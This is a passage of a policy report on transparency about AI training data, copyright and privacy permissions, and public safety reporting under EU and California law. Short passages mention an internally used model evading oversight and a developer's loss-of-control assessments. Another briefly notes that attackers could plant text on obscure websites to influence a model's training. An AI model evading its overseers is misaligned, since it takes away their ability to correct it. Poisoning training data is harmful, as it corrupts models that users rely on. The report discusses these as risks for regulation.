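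The figure of 46 also depends on how the lab reads the law. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab concedes that OpenAI may not have to publish a separate summary for Sol if it built Sol from Luna, but counts them as separate models because both are powerful enough to pose systemic risk. The campaign group Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that companies might also present a new model as an update to an old one to gain time until 2027. The true figure could be lower than 46 if the lab is too strict, or higher because the list includes nothing from Alibaba and Moonshot AI, Chinese developers whose models the lab had discussed in August.

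Enforcement seems to have got large companies to file something, but not yet what the template requires. The lab cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating.

### California's AB 2013 and the xAI lawsuit

California's training data law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics the summary must cover. Some go further than the EU template. Developers must give "the sources or owners of the datasets", which could include licensors that companies don't have to name in Europe. They must also state how many data points the datasets contain, in ranges if they prefer, and whether any of the data is under copyright. But the law doesn't expressly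 require a list of websites or the names of crawlers, and it provides no standard form.

California's AB 2013 applies to systems released since January 2022 and gives the older ones no extra time to comply. The act contains no penalty of its own. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains that the state would probably rely on its Unfair Competition Law to enforce it. OpenAI's disclosure under the act describes the data for all its systems together, in groups such as public material, partners' data and information from users, so an illustrator could not learn from it which model, if any, was trained on her drawings.

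Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the required statements were probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than political speech, and that they give customers useful information for choosing a model. On vagueness, he noted that the law follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list. But he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win if evidence showed that such summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law demands more than it needs to.

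The appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI would undermine other existing and future transparency laws. SB 53 could be vulnerable because it also requires companies to publish information. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page sets out the case against such a ruling, which is that courts should go easier on laws that make companies give accurate facts about their products.

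### Trade secrets and security

The companies' case for secrecy is strongest for choices that cost money to get right. A developer may spend months finding out which sources improve a model and in what proportions, and a rival could skip that work if the results were public. In its complaint, xAI said that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company later told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

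Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Judge Bernal was unconvinced because xAI spoke of the industry in "generalizations and hypotheticals". California says that xAI has never identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Open Future goes further and argues that there is little to hide, because the big developers all start from much the same material: everything publicly available on the web. If so, their domain lists would be almost identical, and a competitor would learn nothing from them.

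Open Future is probably right about ordinary web pages, but its argument does not cover the mix of sources, the filtering, or the problems and answers that companies pay experts to write. The EU template already lets companies withhold most of this. A company can therefore object to publishing those details, but it has a weak case for withholding the names of its crawlers, because a company that runs its crawlers honestly already identifies them to the websites they visit.

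Publishing a list of training sources would also make it easier for someone to plant text on the obscure websites a company copies and so influence its next model, though an attacker can already guess that developers use Wikipedia and large forums. A company could reduce this risk by publishing the list only after training ends, and by checking small sites more carefully before it copies them again.

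The usual reply to both arguments is that smaller developers manage to publish more. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), the study team's article for Tech Policy Press, says that well-funded AI labs "should certainly be able to do it as well". This answers any claim that the form is too much work, but it is less convincing on secrecy, because some of the small developers have easier data to describe. Bria, an image company with high grades, says it trained only on licensed material, for which the template requires little detail. The first Apertus model relied on ready-made public datasets, so its developers had no crawled websites to list. Pleias and the Swiss team also treat openness as part of what they offer, while a company that sells access to a closed model has more to lose from disclosure. NVIDIA is a better comparison, and it got a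 B for transparency on one of its summaries, ahead of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### A disclosure duty that can be checked

The draft below keeps the EU form but closes the gaps that made summaries hard to find or use. The figures are only examples.

| Element | Draft wording | How the authority checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Every provider of a general-purpose model, for each version it offers under its own name | It compares the models on offer with a public register |
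| What | The provider completes every field, or writes "not applicable". It names every public dataset with its version, every crawler, and every domain that supplied more than one million tokens. It gives the amount of each type of data to within 10% | It compares the summary with the provider's own inventory of its data |
| When it applies | At first release, and whenever the provider trains the model on new data | It compares the dates in the inventory with the summary |
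| Deadline | The summary is in the register on the day of release, and any update within 30 days. The provider also has 30 days to tell a website owner whether it used an unlisted domain | It reads the register's date stamps and the provider's log of requests |
| Evidence | The provider keeps its crawl records and a searchable copy of the training text for five years. It names licensors and private suppliers to the authority only | It picks 50 domains and 50 passages from books, and searches for them |
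| Consequence | A fine for each day that an entry is missing or false, and a public mark against the model in the register | It removes the mark once it has verified the correction |

The register and the explicit "not applicable" come from the advice to the AI Office and to companies in *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The spot check is new, and without one nobody outside the company can tell whether a "no" is true.

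The wording does not require companies to list every copyrighted work. In June 2026, California lawmakers were again considering a bill that would, AB 412. According to Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026), the information the bill requires often does not exist. The objection is fair, because a web page rarely states who owns each photograph on it. But a company can record which addresses its crawlers visited and which files it downloaded, because its own systems handle both.

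A search by domain would not help the novelist if the company found her book on a pirate site, so the authority also searches for passages. It could accept a sample from her and report whether it found a match. Keeping the text for five years costs money and conflicts with people's right to have their personal data deleted. A law would need to limit use of the stored copy to inspections and let the company delete personal data on request, even if that leaves the record slightly incomplete.

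States could share one register and accept one form under a treaty. OpenAI now writes one document for Europe and another for California, and readers have to combine them. A common form would save companies work, which gives them a reason to support it, but governments would have to agree on what counts as a trade secret. They could start with crawler names and dataset versions, which companies have the weakest grounds for hiding.

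## Permission to use training data

Training a model on a memoir raises two legal questions. Copyright law determines whether the company needed permission to copy the book, and data protection law determines whether it could process facts about the people in it, such as the author's brother. A licence from the publisher would settle only the copyright question, because a publisher cannot sign away the brother's rights. Data protection law can also apply to material that copyright may not protect, such as a list of names and home addresses, which consists entirely of personal data.

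### Copyright: exceptions and licences

Developers copy works when they download and store them to train a model, so they need either the owner's permission or an exception in the law.

| Model | May a developer copy without permission? | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU exception | Yes, if it has lawful access and the owner has not opted out | Yes, except against research organisations |
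| US fair use | Sometimes, depending on the purpose and the harm to the owner | Only by suing and winning |
| Japan's exception | Usually, even for profit | Not in general, though the exception excludes uses that harm the owner unreasonably |
| Licensing | No | Yes, by not signing |

The EU exception dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT. It covers "text and data mining", which is automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and correlations. Developers may keep their copies only as long as the mining requires, as the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026) explains. Under a separate article, universities and museums can mine works for research even if the owner objects. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of scholars, thought the general exception could cover some training operations but "certainly not all aspects" of a model's life cycle. It also wanted further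 study of cases where a company sells a model trained for research.

Fair use is a defence that an American court assesses after someone sues, so nobody knows for certain whether a particular use is fair until a court rules. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use that gives the material a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to be found fair.

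Since 2019, Japan's Copyright Act has allowed any use whose purpose is not to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings in a work. Extracting word patterns from a million novels normally qualifies. Under guidance that the Agency for Cultural Affairs published in 2024, training a model to reproduce a particular illustrator's drawings does not qualify. Copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis does not qualify either, because that would harm the owner unreasonably.

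Licensing pays the owner and assures the developer that it may use the work. In 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, licensed its journalism to OpenAI in a deal that the newspaper reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Deals like this suit owners of large archives, but a developer that spent ten minutes contacting the owner of each of five million websites would need more than 400 person-years, before any negotiation. Collecting societies, which already license music for many composers at once, could shorten the work, but only for authors who have joined one.

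### The American rulings

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the books Anthropic used to train Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that the training was fair use because Anthropic used the books to train a model to write something different. He also accepted that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded millions of other books from pirate sites to build a permanent library, and he did not accept that later training on them excused this. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called the ruling a "somewhat nuanced path".

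Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the company will pay about $3,000 a book, and authors and publishers have claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work a defendant deliberately infringes, so a trial could have cost Anthropic between about $360 million and $72 billion. That range helps explain why Anthropic agreed to pay so much even though it had won on the training claims. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, and the settlement gives it no licence for future training.

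Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful because a model could flood the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that argument. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both decisions depend on the evidence in their own cases.

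The first American appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on headnotes, short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' database Westlaw. Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025) reports that Ross called this use "spectacularly transformative". According to Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the court held that copyright protected 2,243 of the headnotes and that using them to build a competitor to Westlaw was not fair use.

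Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that the court's reasoning threatens chatbot developers too. The court stressed that Ross was not a generative AI case, though lawyers expect to test the ruling's reach in pending lawsuits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling probably matters most for products that replace their sources. A chatbot that summarises news for people who would otherwise read a newspaper is much more like Ross's tool than a coding assistant trained partly on novels is.

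Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had harmed an emerging market for training licences, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. This argument is partly circular, because a copyright owner loses licence fees only if the law requires a licence. But each licensing deal a developer signs makes it harder to claim that the market doesn't exist.

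### The European rulings

A German case shows how much can depend on an opt-out's wording. The non-profit LAION was building a dataset of links to images when it downloaded a photograph from an agency's website whose terms forbade automated copying. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. It also suggested that an opt-out in ordinary language could be machine-readable, contrary to the prevailing view described in Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*. A higher court dismissed the photographer's appeal in December 2025, finding no proof that software could interpret such an opt-out when LAION copied the picture in 2021. Other national courts have used different tests. The law firm Garrigues reports that a Dutch court looked at whether a machine could detect and process the opt-out in practice, while a Danish court accepted text in a web page policy.

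Courts also disagree about whether a trained model contains copies. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. It held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that this was a form of copying, and that the mining exception did not cover it. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs because it did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain. The two courts applied different statutes to different evidence, but a developer selling one model in both countries still faces conflicting rulings.

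The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of this. Its first generative AI case began when a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over answers from the Gemini chatbot. The publisher's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini's summary described a 25-metre pool that the article did not mention, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

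On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the court, recommended that the judges not answer the questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). There was no evidence that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. The press publishers' right covers "online use" of articles, and he did not consider training to be such a use. He added that the mining exception generally allows training, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical questions were provisional.

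Szpunar was stricter about answers that draw on articles a chatbot retrieves from the web. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), such an answer may infringe the publisher's rights if the chatbot bypassed a paywall, or if the answer copies the article's expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. By this test, a publisher could sell a licence to train on its articles separately from a licence to use them in answering news questions.

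Whether publishers can bargain over either is disputed. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 premises about the market in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. When the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation of Google in December 2025, one concern was that publishers could not keep their articles out of AI summaries without risking their search traffic, which would make an opt-out of little use to newspapers that depend on that traffic.

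### How an opt-out works and where it fails

A site owner usually opts out with robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of the site. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, the owner writes `User-agent: GPTBot` and, on the next line, `Disallow: /`, where the slash stands for the whole site. A compliant crawler requests this file first, follows the rules under its own name, or the general rules if there are none, and skips the pages they exclude. Compliance is voluntary because the file does not block access to the site.

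Robots.txt was designed to control where crawlers go, not what companies do with the pages afterwards. An owner who wants to appear in search results but not in training data needs the company to offer a separate robots.txt name for each purpose. Google offers the name Google-Extended, which a site can block while still admitting the search crawler. Newer standards let owners specify which uses they refuse. TDMRep lets an owner reserve text and data mining rights over particular pages or files, and a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force has been drafting a common vocabulary for refusing AI training. A photographer can also put a notice in an image's metadata, but the notice is lost if a website strips the metadata.

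All of these opt-outs work only if the crawler reaches a copy that carries the notice. Suppose an essayist blocks every AI crawler on 1 June. The April edition of the Common Crawl archive already contains one of her essays from her site, and a newspaper that reprinted it has no such block. A developer that downloads the archive in September gets both copies without visiting her site. A pirate site could supply a third, and its operator would have no reason to pass on her objection.

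Authors often don't control the websites that carry their work, and site owners can't block crawlers that developers don't name. The AI Accountability Lab found that companies rarely explain what they do when a public dataset is taken down over copyright, or how they exclude copyrighted material from such datasets. It also cites a report in The Atlantic that Common Crawl ignored paywalls. *Copyright and wrong*, a set of slides on the EU exception, lists two further gaps, the lack of a central register of opt-outs and the lack of a remedy for past infringement. A register could identify works by their content instead of their web address, which would help with reposted copies, but someone would have to verify who owns each work.

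Opt-outs also hinder people who aren't training commercial models. Longpre and colleagues found in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that, within about a year, sites had fully restricted some 28% of the text from the most actively maintained sources in a widely used web dataset. A European university may have a legal right to mine those pages, but a technical block aimed at AI companies can still stop its crawler. Many researchers, unlike well-funded developers, cannot afford to buy access.

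### The Code's copyright chapter

The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns the general duty to respect copyright into five measures. Signatories promise to:

- maintain and follow a copyright policy, and name who is responsible for it
- crawl only lawfully accessible material, without getting past paywalls, and leave out websites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale
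- obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs
- use proportionate safeguards against infringing output, and forbid infringing uses in their terms
- provide a contact point for rights holders and deal with their complaints

The second and third measures are the easiest to check, because site owners can compare the rules in their robots.txt files with the visits in their server logs. But these measures cover only crawling by a signatory or on its behalf. Signatories make no equally specific promise to check how opt-outs were treated in datasets they download from others. "Proportionate" safeguards are harder to judge, and the chapter sets no maximum rate at which a model may reproduce protected text. The chapter also does not bind every large developer, because Meta refused to sign the Code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

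### Facts about people

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, even when the data is already public. Consent is one basis, but a developer cannot realistically ask everyone mentioned on the web. Most rely on "legitimate interests", which requires three steps. The company must identify a lawful interest, such as building a chatbot. It must show that it needs the data and could not do as well with less. Then it must weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Using a minister's speech will usually pass the last step, but using a teenager's forum post about an eating disorder may not. Health data also needs a further legal ground.

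In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, depending on the facts. One relevant fact is what people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on whether they posted the information publicly and whether the site allowed scraping. Developers can improve their case by removing names, excluding sensitive sites and letting people object before training starts.

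The board also said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous. To call it anonymous, a developer has to show that the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use, even if the training was unlawful. If it is not, unlawful training can affect whether the developer may keep using the model, and a regulator may order the developer to erase it. Another company that adopts the model should check how its developer obtained the data.

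In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of its adult European users. On a preliminary assessment, it accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interests, partly because Meta had told users about the training and let them object. Six months later, the European Commission proposed stating expressly in the GDPR that developers can rely on legitimate interests for AI, and giving people an unconditional right to object. This would help developers plan, but people can only object to training they know about, and someone whose neighbour wrote about her on a blog may never learn that the post was used.

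Getting permission to train on customers' chats should be simpler, because the company knows who its users are and can ask them. In August 2025 Anthropic told users of its consumer products to choose whether it could train on their chats. It keeps the chats of those who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who refuse. The policy does not apply to business customers. OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless the user turns this off, but does not train on business customers' data by default. Under EU law, a setting that is on by default does not count as consent, so a company that uses one there needs another legal basis. Even users who choose freely can consent only for themselves, and their chats may include information about other people, such as a sister's illness.

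### Why a model cannot simply forget

A company can delete a chat from its files in seconds. But once it has trained a model on the chat, it can't delete the chat's effect separately, because that effect is spread across billions of parameters that also store what the model learned from other data. Retraining the model without the chat would remove its effect, but for a leading model, this could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a single deletion request.

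Cheaper methods are less certain to remove information from a model. An output filter can stop a chatbot from giving a person's address, but the address may remain in the model. "Unlearning" methods adjust the parameters to suppress particular information. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several of these methods and found that models still retained about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine way to save memory. A model that passes the developer's test can therefore fail the same test after a customer compresses it.

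Copyright and privacy law can also conflict. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit. The order ended after some months, but until then the newspaper's claim took priority over users' wish to have their conversations erased. The simplest protection is to remove sensitive data before training, since every later remedy is more expensive and less reliable.

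### A duty that different systems could share

Suppose a company trains a model in Tokyo on European pages whose owners have opted out. Japanese law usually allows this. If the company sells the model in Europe, the AI Act requires it to have a policy for respecting EU opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. But copyright law normally applies only where the copying happens, so the owners may have no infringement claim. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar who examined this conflict in *Copyright the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025), told MLex that the AI Act's approach is "simply not how copyright law works", according to *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

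A treaty that required permission would make Japan narrow its exception and the United States give up part of fair use. One that guaranteed a right to train would remove the European opt-out. Personal data is no easier, because the United States has no general federal privacy law with which to match the GDPR. States could more readily agree on how companies collect web pages and what records they keep, leaving each country to decide whether the copying was lawful. The dates and periods in this draft are illustrative:

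From 1 January 2028, any company that collects web pages to train a general-purpose AI model must give its crawlers a published name and must not bypass a login, paywall or other technical lock. Each time it copies from a site, it must save the site's robots.txt file and any other machine-readable notice about AI training, with the date. A company that uses pages collected by someone else must obtain the same records. The company must keep the records for five years after it stops offering the model, and give the national authority the records for any site within 15 working days of a request. If a record is missing or false, the company pays a fine, and the authority presumes that the site had refused permission.

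Much of the rule on technical locks already exists in the 1996 WIPO Copyright Treaty, which the EU, the United States, Japan and China have all joined. The treaty requires legal protection against bypassing the technical measures that authors use to protect their works. The robots.txt records for a crawl of five million sites would fit on a memory stick, since at five kilobytes per file they would take up about 25 gigabytes. Common Crawl already archives the robots.txt files it collects.

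An authority could check compliance by setting up test sites with different notices and comparing their server logs with the company's records. Companies that crawled under a false name would be harder to detect, but the authority could expose some of them by searching the training text for known passages, as proposed for the disclosure duty.

The duty would give rights holders evidence, though they will object that it gives them neither payment nor a veto, and in Japan a recorded refusal might change nothing. The publisher Like Company could not show that Google had trained on its articles. With these records, it could at least have found out whether Google had collected the articles for training.

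## Public reports on models and safety practices

Customers, researchers and governments rely on three documents to learn what a model can do and how its developer handles the dangers. A safety framework contains the company's rules for managing severe risks, a system card describes one model, and a periodic risk report describes risk across the whole company on a given date.

### What belongs in each document

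A safety framework is mostly a set of if-then rules. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, for example, the company must block more requests and guard the model's weights more closely before releasing it. The framework should therefore state the danger levels, the tests for them, the safeguards each level requires, and who makes the decision. *California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address. They include outside assessments, protecting unreleased weights from theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight.

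Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*). These estimates can give regulators time to prepare, for example by hiring biologists if a company expects to reach a new level of biological risk within a year.

A system card should give the model's intended uses, its test results, and the safeguards and how well they work. The Code requires a version called the Model Report, in which the company must also justify its view that the remaining risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For instance, a company might argue that its model is safe because it cannot operate a web browser. If the company later adds a browser, readers can see that the argument no longer holds. The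 report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the company to show only flattering ones.

System cards go out of date when a company gives a model new tools, and they can leave out models that only staff use. A periodic risk report, such as Anthropic's of August 2026, can cover both the new tools and the internal models. METR compared that report with the company's private figures.

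### What California and the EU require

| | SB 53 | Safety chapter of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish it | Signatories give it to the AI Office |
| Report on each model | Developers publish it on or before the day of deployment | Signatories normally give it to the AI Office by the day the model goes on the EU market |
| Periodic report | Large developers send the state's emergency services office a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Signatories normally update the report on their most capable models every six months, for the AI Office |
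| Redactions | Allowed for trade secrets, security and public safety | None in the AI Office's copy, unless national security law requires them |

SB 53 gives the public much more information than the Code does. Code signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. But neither text requires companies to publish periodic reports, and California exempts the quarterly summaries from its Public Records Act. The public will therefore see regular reports on companies' internal models only if the companies volunteer them.

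SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, but the law does not assign anyone to check whether the redactions were necessary. The penalty clause covers only large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

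The deadline for disclosing changes also leaves a gap. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could arguably drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later.

### The Code's transparency chapter

Despite its name, the Code's transparency chapter is mainly about papers that the public never sees. It applies to signatories' general-purpose models, including those below the threshold for systemic risk, though most free and open-source models are exempt. Signatories can use a standard *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who may receive each item. National authorities can also obtain some of the information through the AI Office, often in less precise form. These are some of the items:

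| Item | AI Office | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | Nothing |
| Computation and energy used in training | To two significant figures | Nothing |
| How the developer cleaned the data | A description | The same description |
| Checks for bias in the data | A description | Nothing |
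| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Nothing | A description |

Developers give business customers information about their models without being asked, and normally have 14 days to answer further questions. The AI Office has to request its information and give a reason. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (European Union, 2025) says signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, but only encourages them to "consider" publishing any of it. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* criticises that choice and calls for public reporting.

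The institute is right that items such as bias checks should be public, since they would help a hospital or a job applicant and reveal little to a rival. The case for confidentiality is stronger for exact figures on computation, which the form lets an official see without giving them to competitors. If the only duty were to publish, companies would probably fight to publish nothing.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

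Since February 2025, the OECD has invited organisations to answer a questionnaire on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima Code, and it publishes the answers. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NEC.

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed reports from 20 organisations. They found that larger technology companies tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for assessing risks to society as a whole. Few of the other organisations had tools for marking AI-generated content. Each organisation described its own practices, so the findings show which practices organisations say they use, but not whether those practices work.

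The OECD has since opened a second version to a wider range of organisations, including those that only use AI systems. They can report whenever they like, so a company's latest report may be older than several of its models. The next analysis will use reports received by 1 September 2026. The questionnaire covers an organisation's general practices, so it can't replace a system card.

### Scoring companies on what they publish

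*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that go into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens after release. One indicator is whether the company has published the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat its risk tests. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

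| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

The average fell from 58 to about 41, but both the indicators and the companies changed between editions. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The four newcomers averaged about 22, while the five companies that left after 2024 had averaged about 63. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49. The change of companies therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall, and harder indicators may explain some of the rest.

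Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named the company that supplied its computing power, but neither gave this information in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

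IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers. But IBM said its model cost about $10 million, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions, so rivals probably had less to gain from IBM's disclosures. A high score is also not evidence of safety, because a company gets the point for publishing a risk test regardless of the result.

The 2025 edition was still the latest on the index's website in July 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's grades are newer, but they cover only summaries of training data.

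### Where disclosure fails

Companies have a commercial reason to advertise what a model can do, whereas any risks they publish can be used against them in court. Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 published results on their model's capabilities, but only 4 published risk results at release. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

Publishing every test in full would create other problems. A detailed test of knowledge about biological weapons could show an attacker which steps matter most, and developers might train later models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. An authority or outside evaluator can repeat such a test confidentially. Companies have little excuse for withholding the code and prompts for tests on less dangerous subjects, such as whether a model treats people unequally.

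A good system card is of limited use if it comes late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. SB 53 requires developers to publish the report by the day of deployment, but its definition of deployment excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company could try to describe an early public release as that kind of access.

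In September 2026 the Midas Project, an outside watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, it noticed the missing assessments only because OpenAI had said in advance what it would publish, and similar omissions by a company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to catch.

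A company can also cover every required topic while committing to very little. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" using outside assessors, so a company could write that it consults them when appropriate. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a sample framework based largely on the EU Code, with example wording and blanks to fill in. It saves an honest company work, but a careless one could adopt the text without hiring anyone to run the tests.

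Secrecy is sometimes justified. Google told the index's researchers that exact figures for training computation, combined with other details, could help competitors reconstruct its methods and attackers find weaknesses. Anthropic gave a less specific reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, that the information was proprietary. A reader cannot weigh that claim without knowing what harm each disclosure would do. The security argument is also weaker because eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their model weights from theft in enough detail to earn the index's point for that indicator.

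### Evidence for later rules

Singer and colleagues make the best argument for disclosure in their case for SB 53, which is that legislators need the information before they can write good rules. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. If companies reported how much computation their models used and what the models can do, the department could see which dangerous models fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The transparency report doesn't have to include computation, so the department may have to rely on voluntary statements such as Kaplan's.

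Published frameworks also help outsiders see whether a rule changes what companies do. After the EU's Code listed harmful manipulation among its main risks, Google added it to its framework. The timing doesn't prove that the Code caused the change, but without a published framework nobody outside Google could have noticed it.

Asking precise questions can bring out new facts even when companies have no legal duty to answer. When companies were first asked to file their own reports for the index, in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators each. But fewer companies took part the next year, so legislators can't rely on voluntary disclosure.

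SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and format, so their evidence may not be comparable. If one company reports how much its model helps novices in a laboratory and another reports a score on written questions, a legislator can't tell which model is more dangerous. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. More detail would make the evidence easier to use, and a legal minimum would limit how much companies could cut from their frameworks to avoid liability.

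### A reporting duty with numbered tests

The draft below would apply to any company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or whose model the authority has designated because of its capabilities. The figures are only examples.

| | Safety framework | System card | Risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it contains | A numbered list of the danger levels, the tests for each, and the safeguards that follow | The result of every numbered test, or the reason the company did not run it, and whether each safeguard is in place | The highest danger level any model has reached, including models that only staff use, and every departure from the framework |
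| When the company publishes it | 30 days before it first releases a model under the framework, and 30 days before any change that weakens it takes effect | By the day anyone outside the company except a hired tester can use the model, and again before any change that could raise the risk | Every 31 January and 31 July |
| What the authority also receives | The full text and all earlier versions | The full text, the test materials, and 50 samples that the authority picks at random from the log of each test | The full text and a list of all models in internal use |

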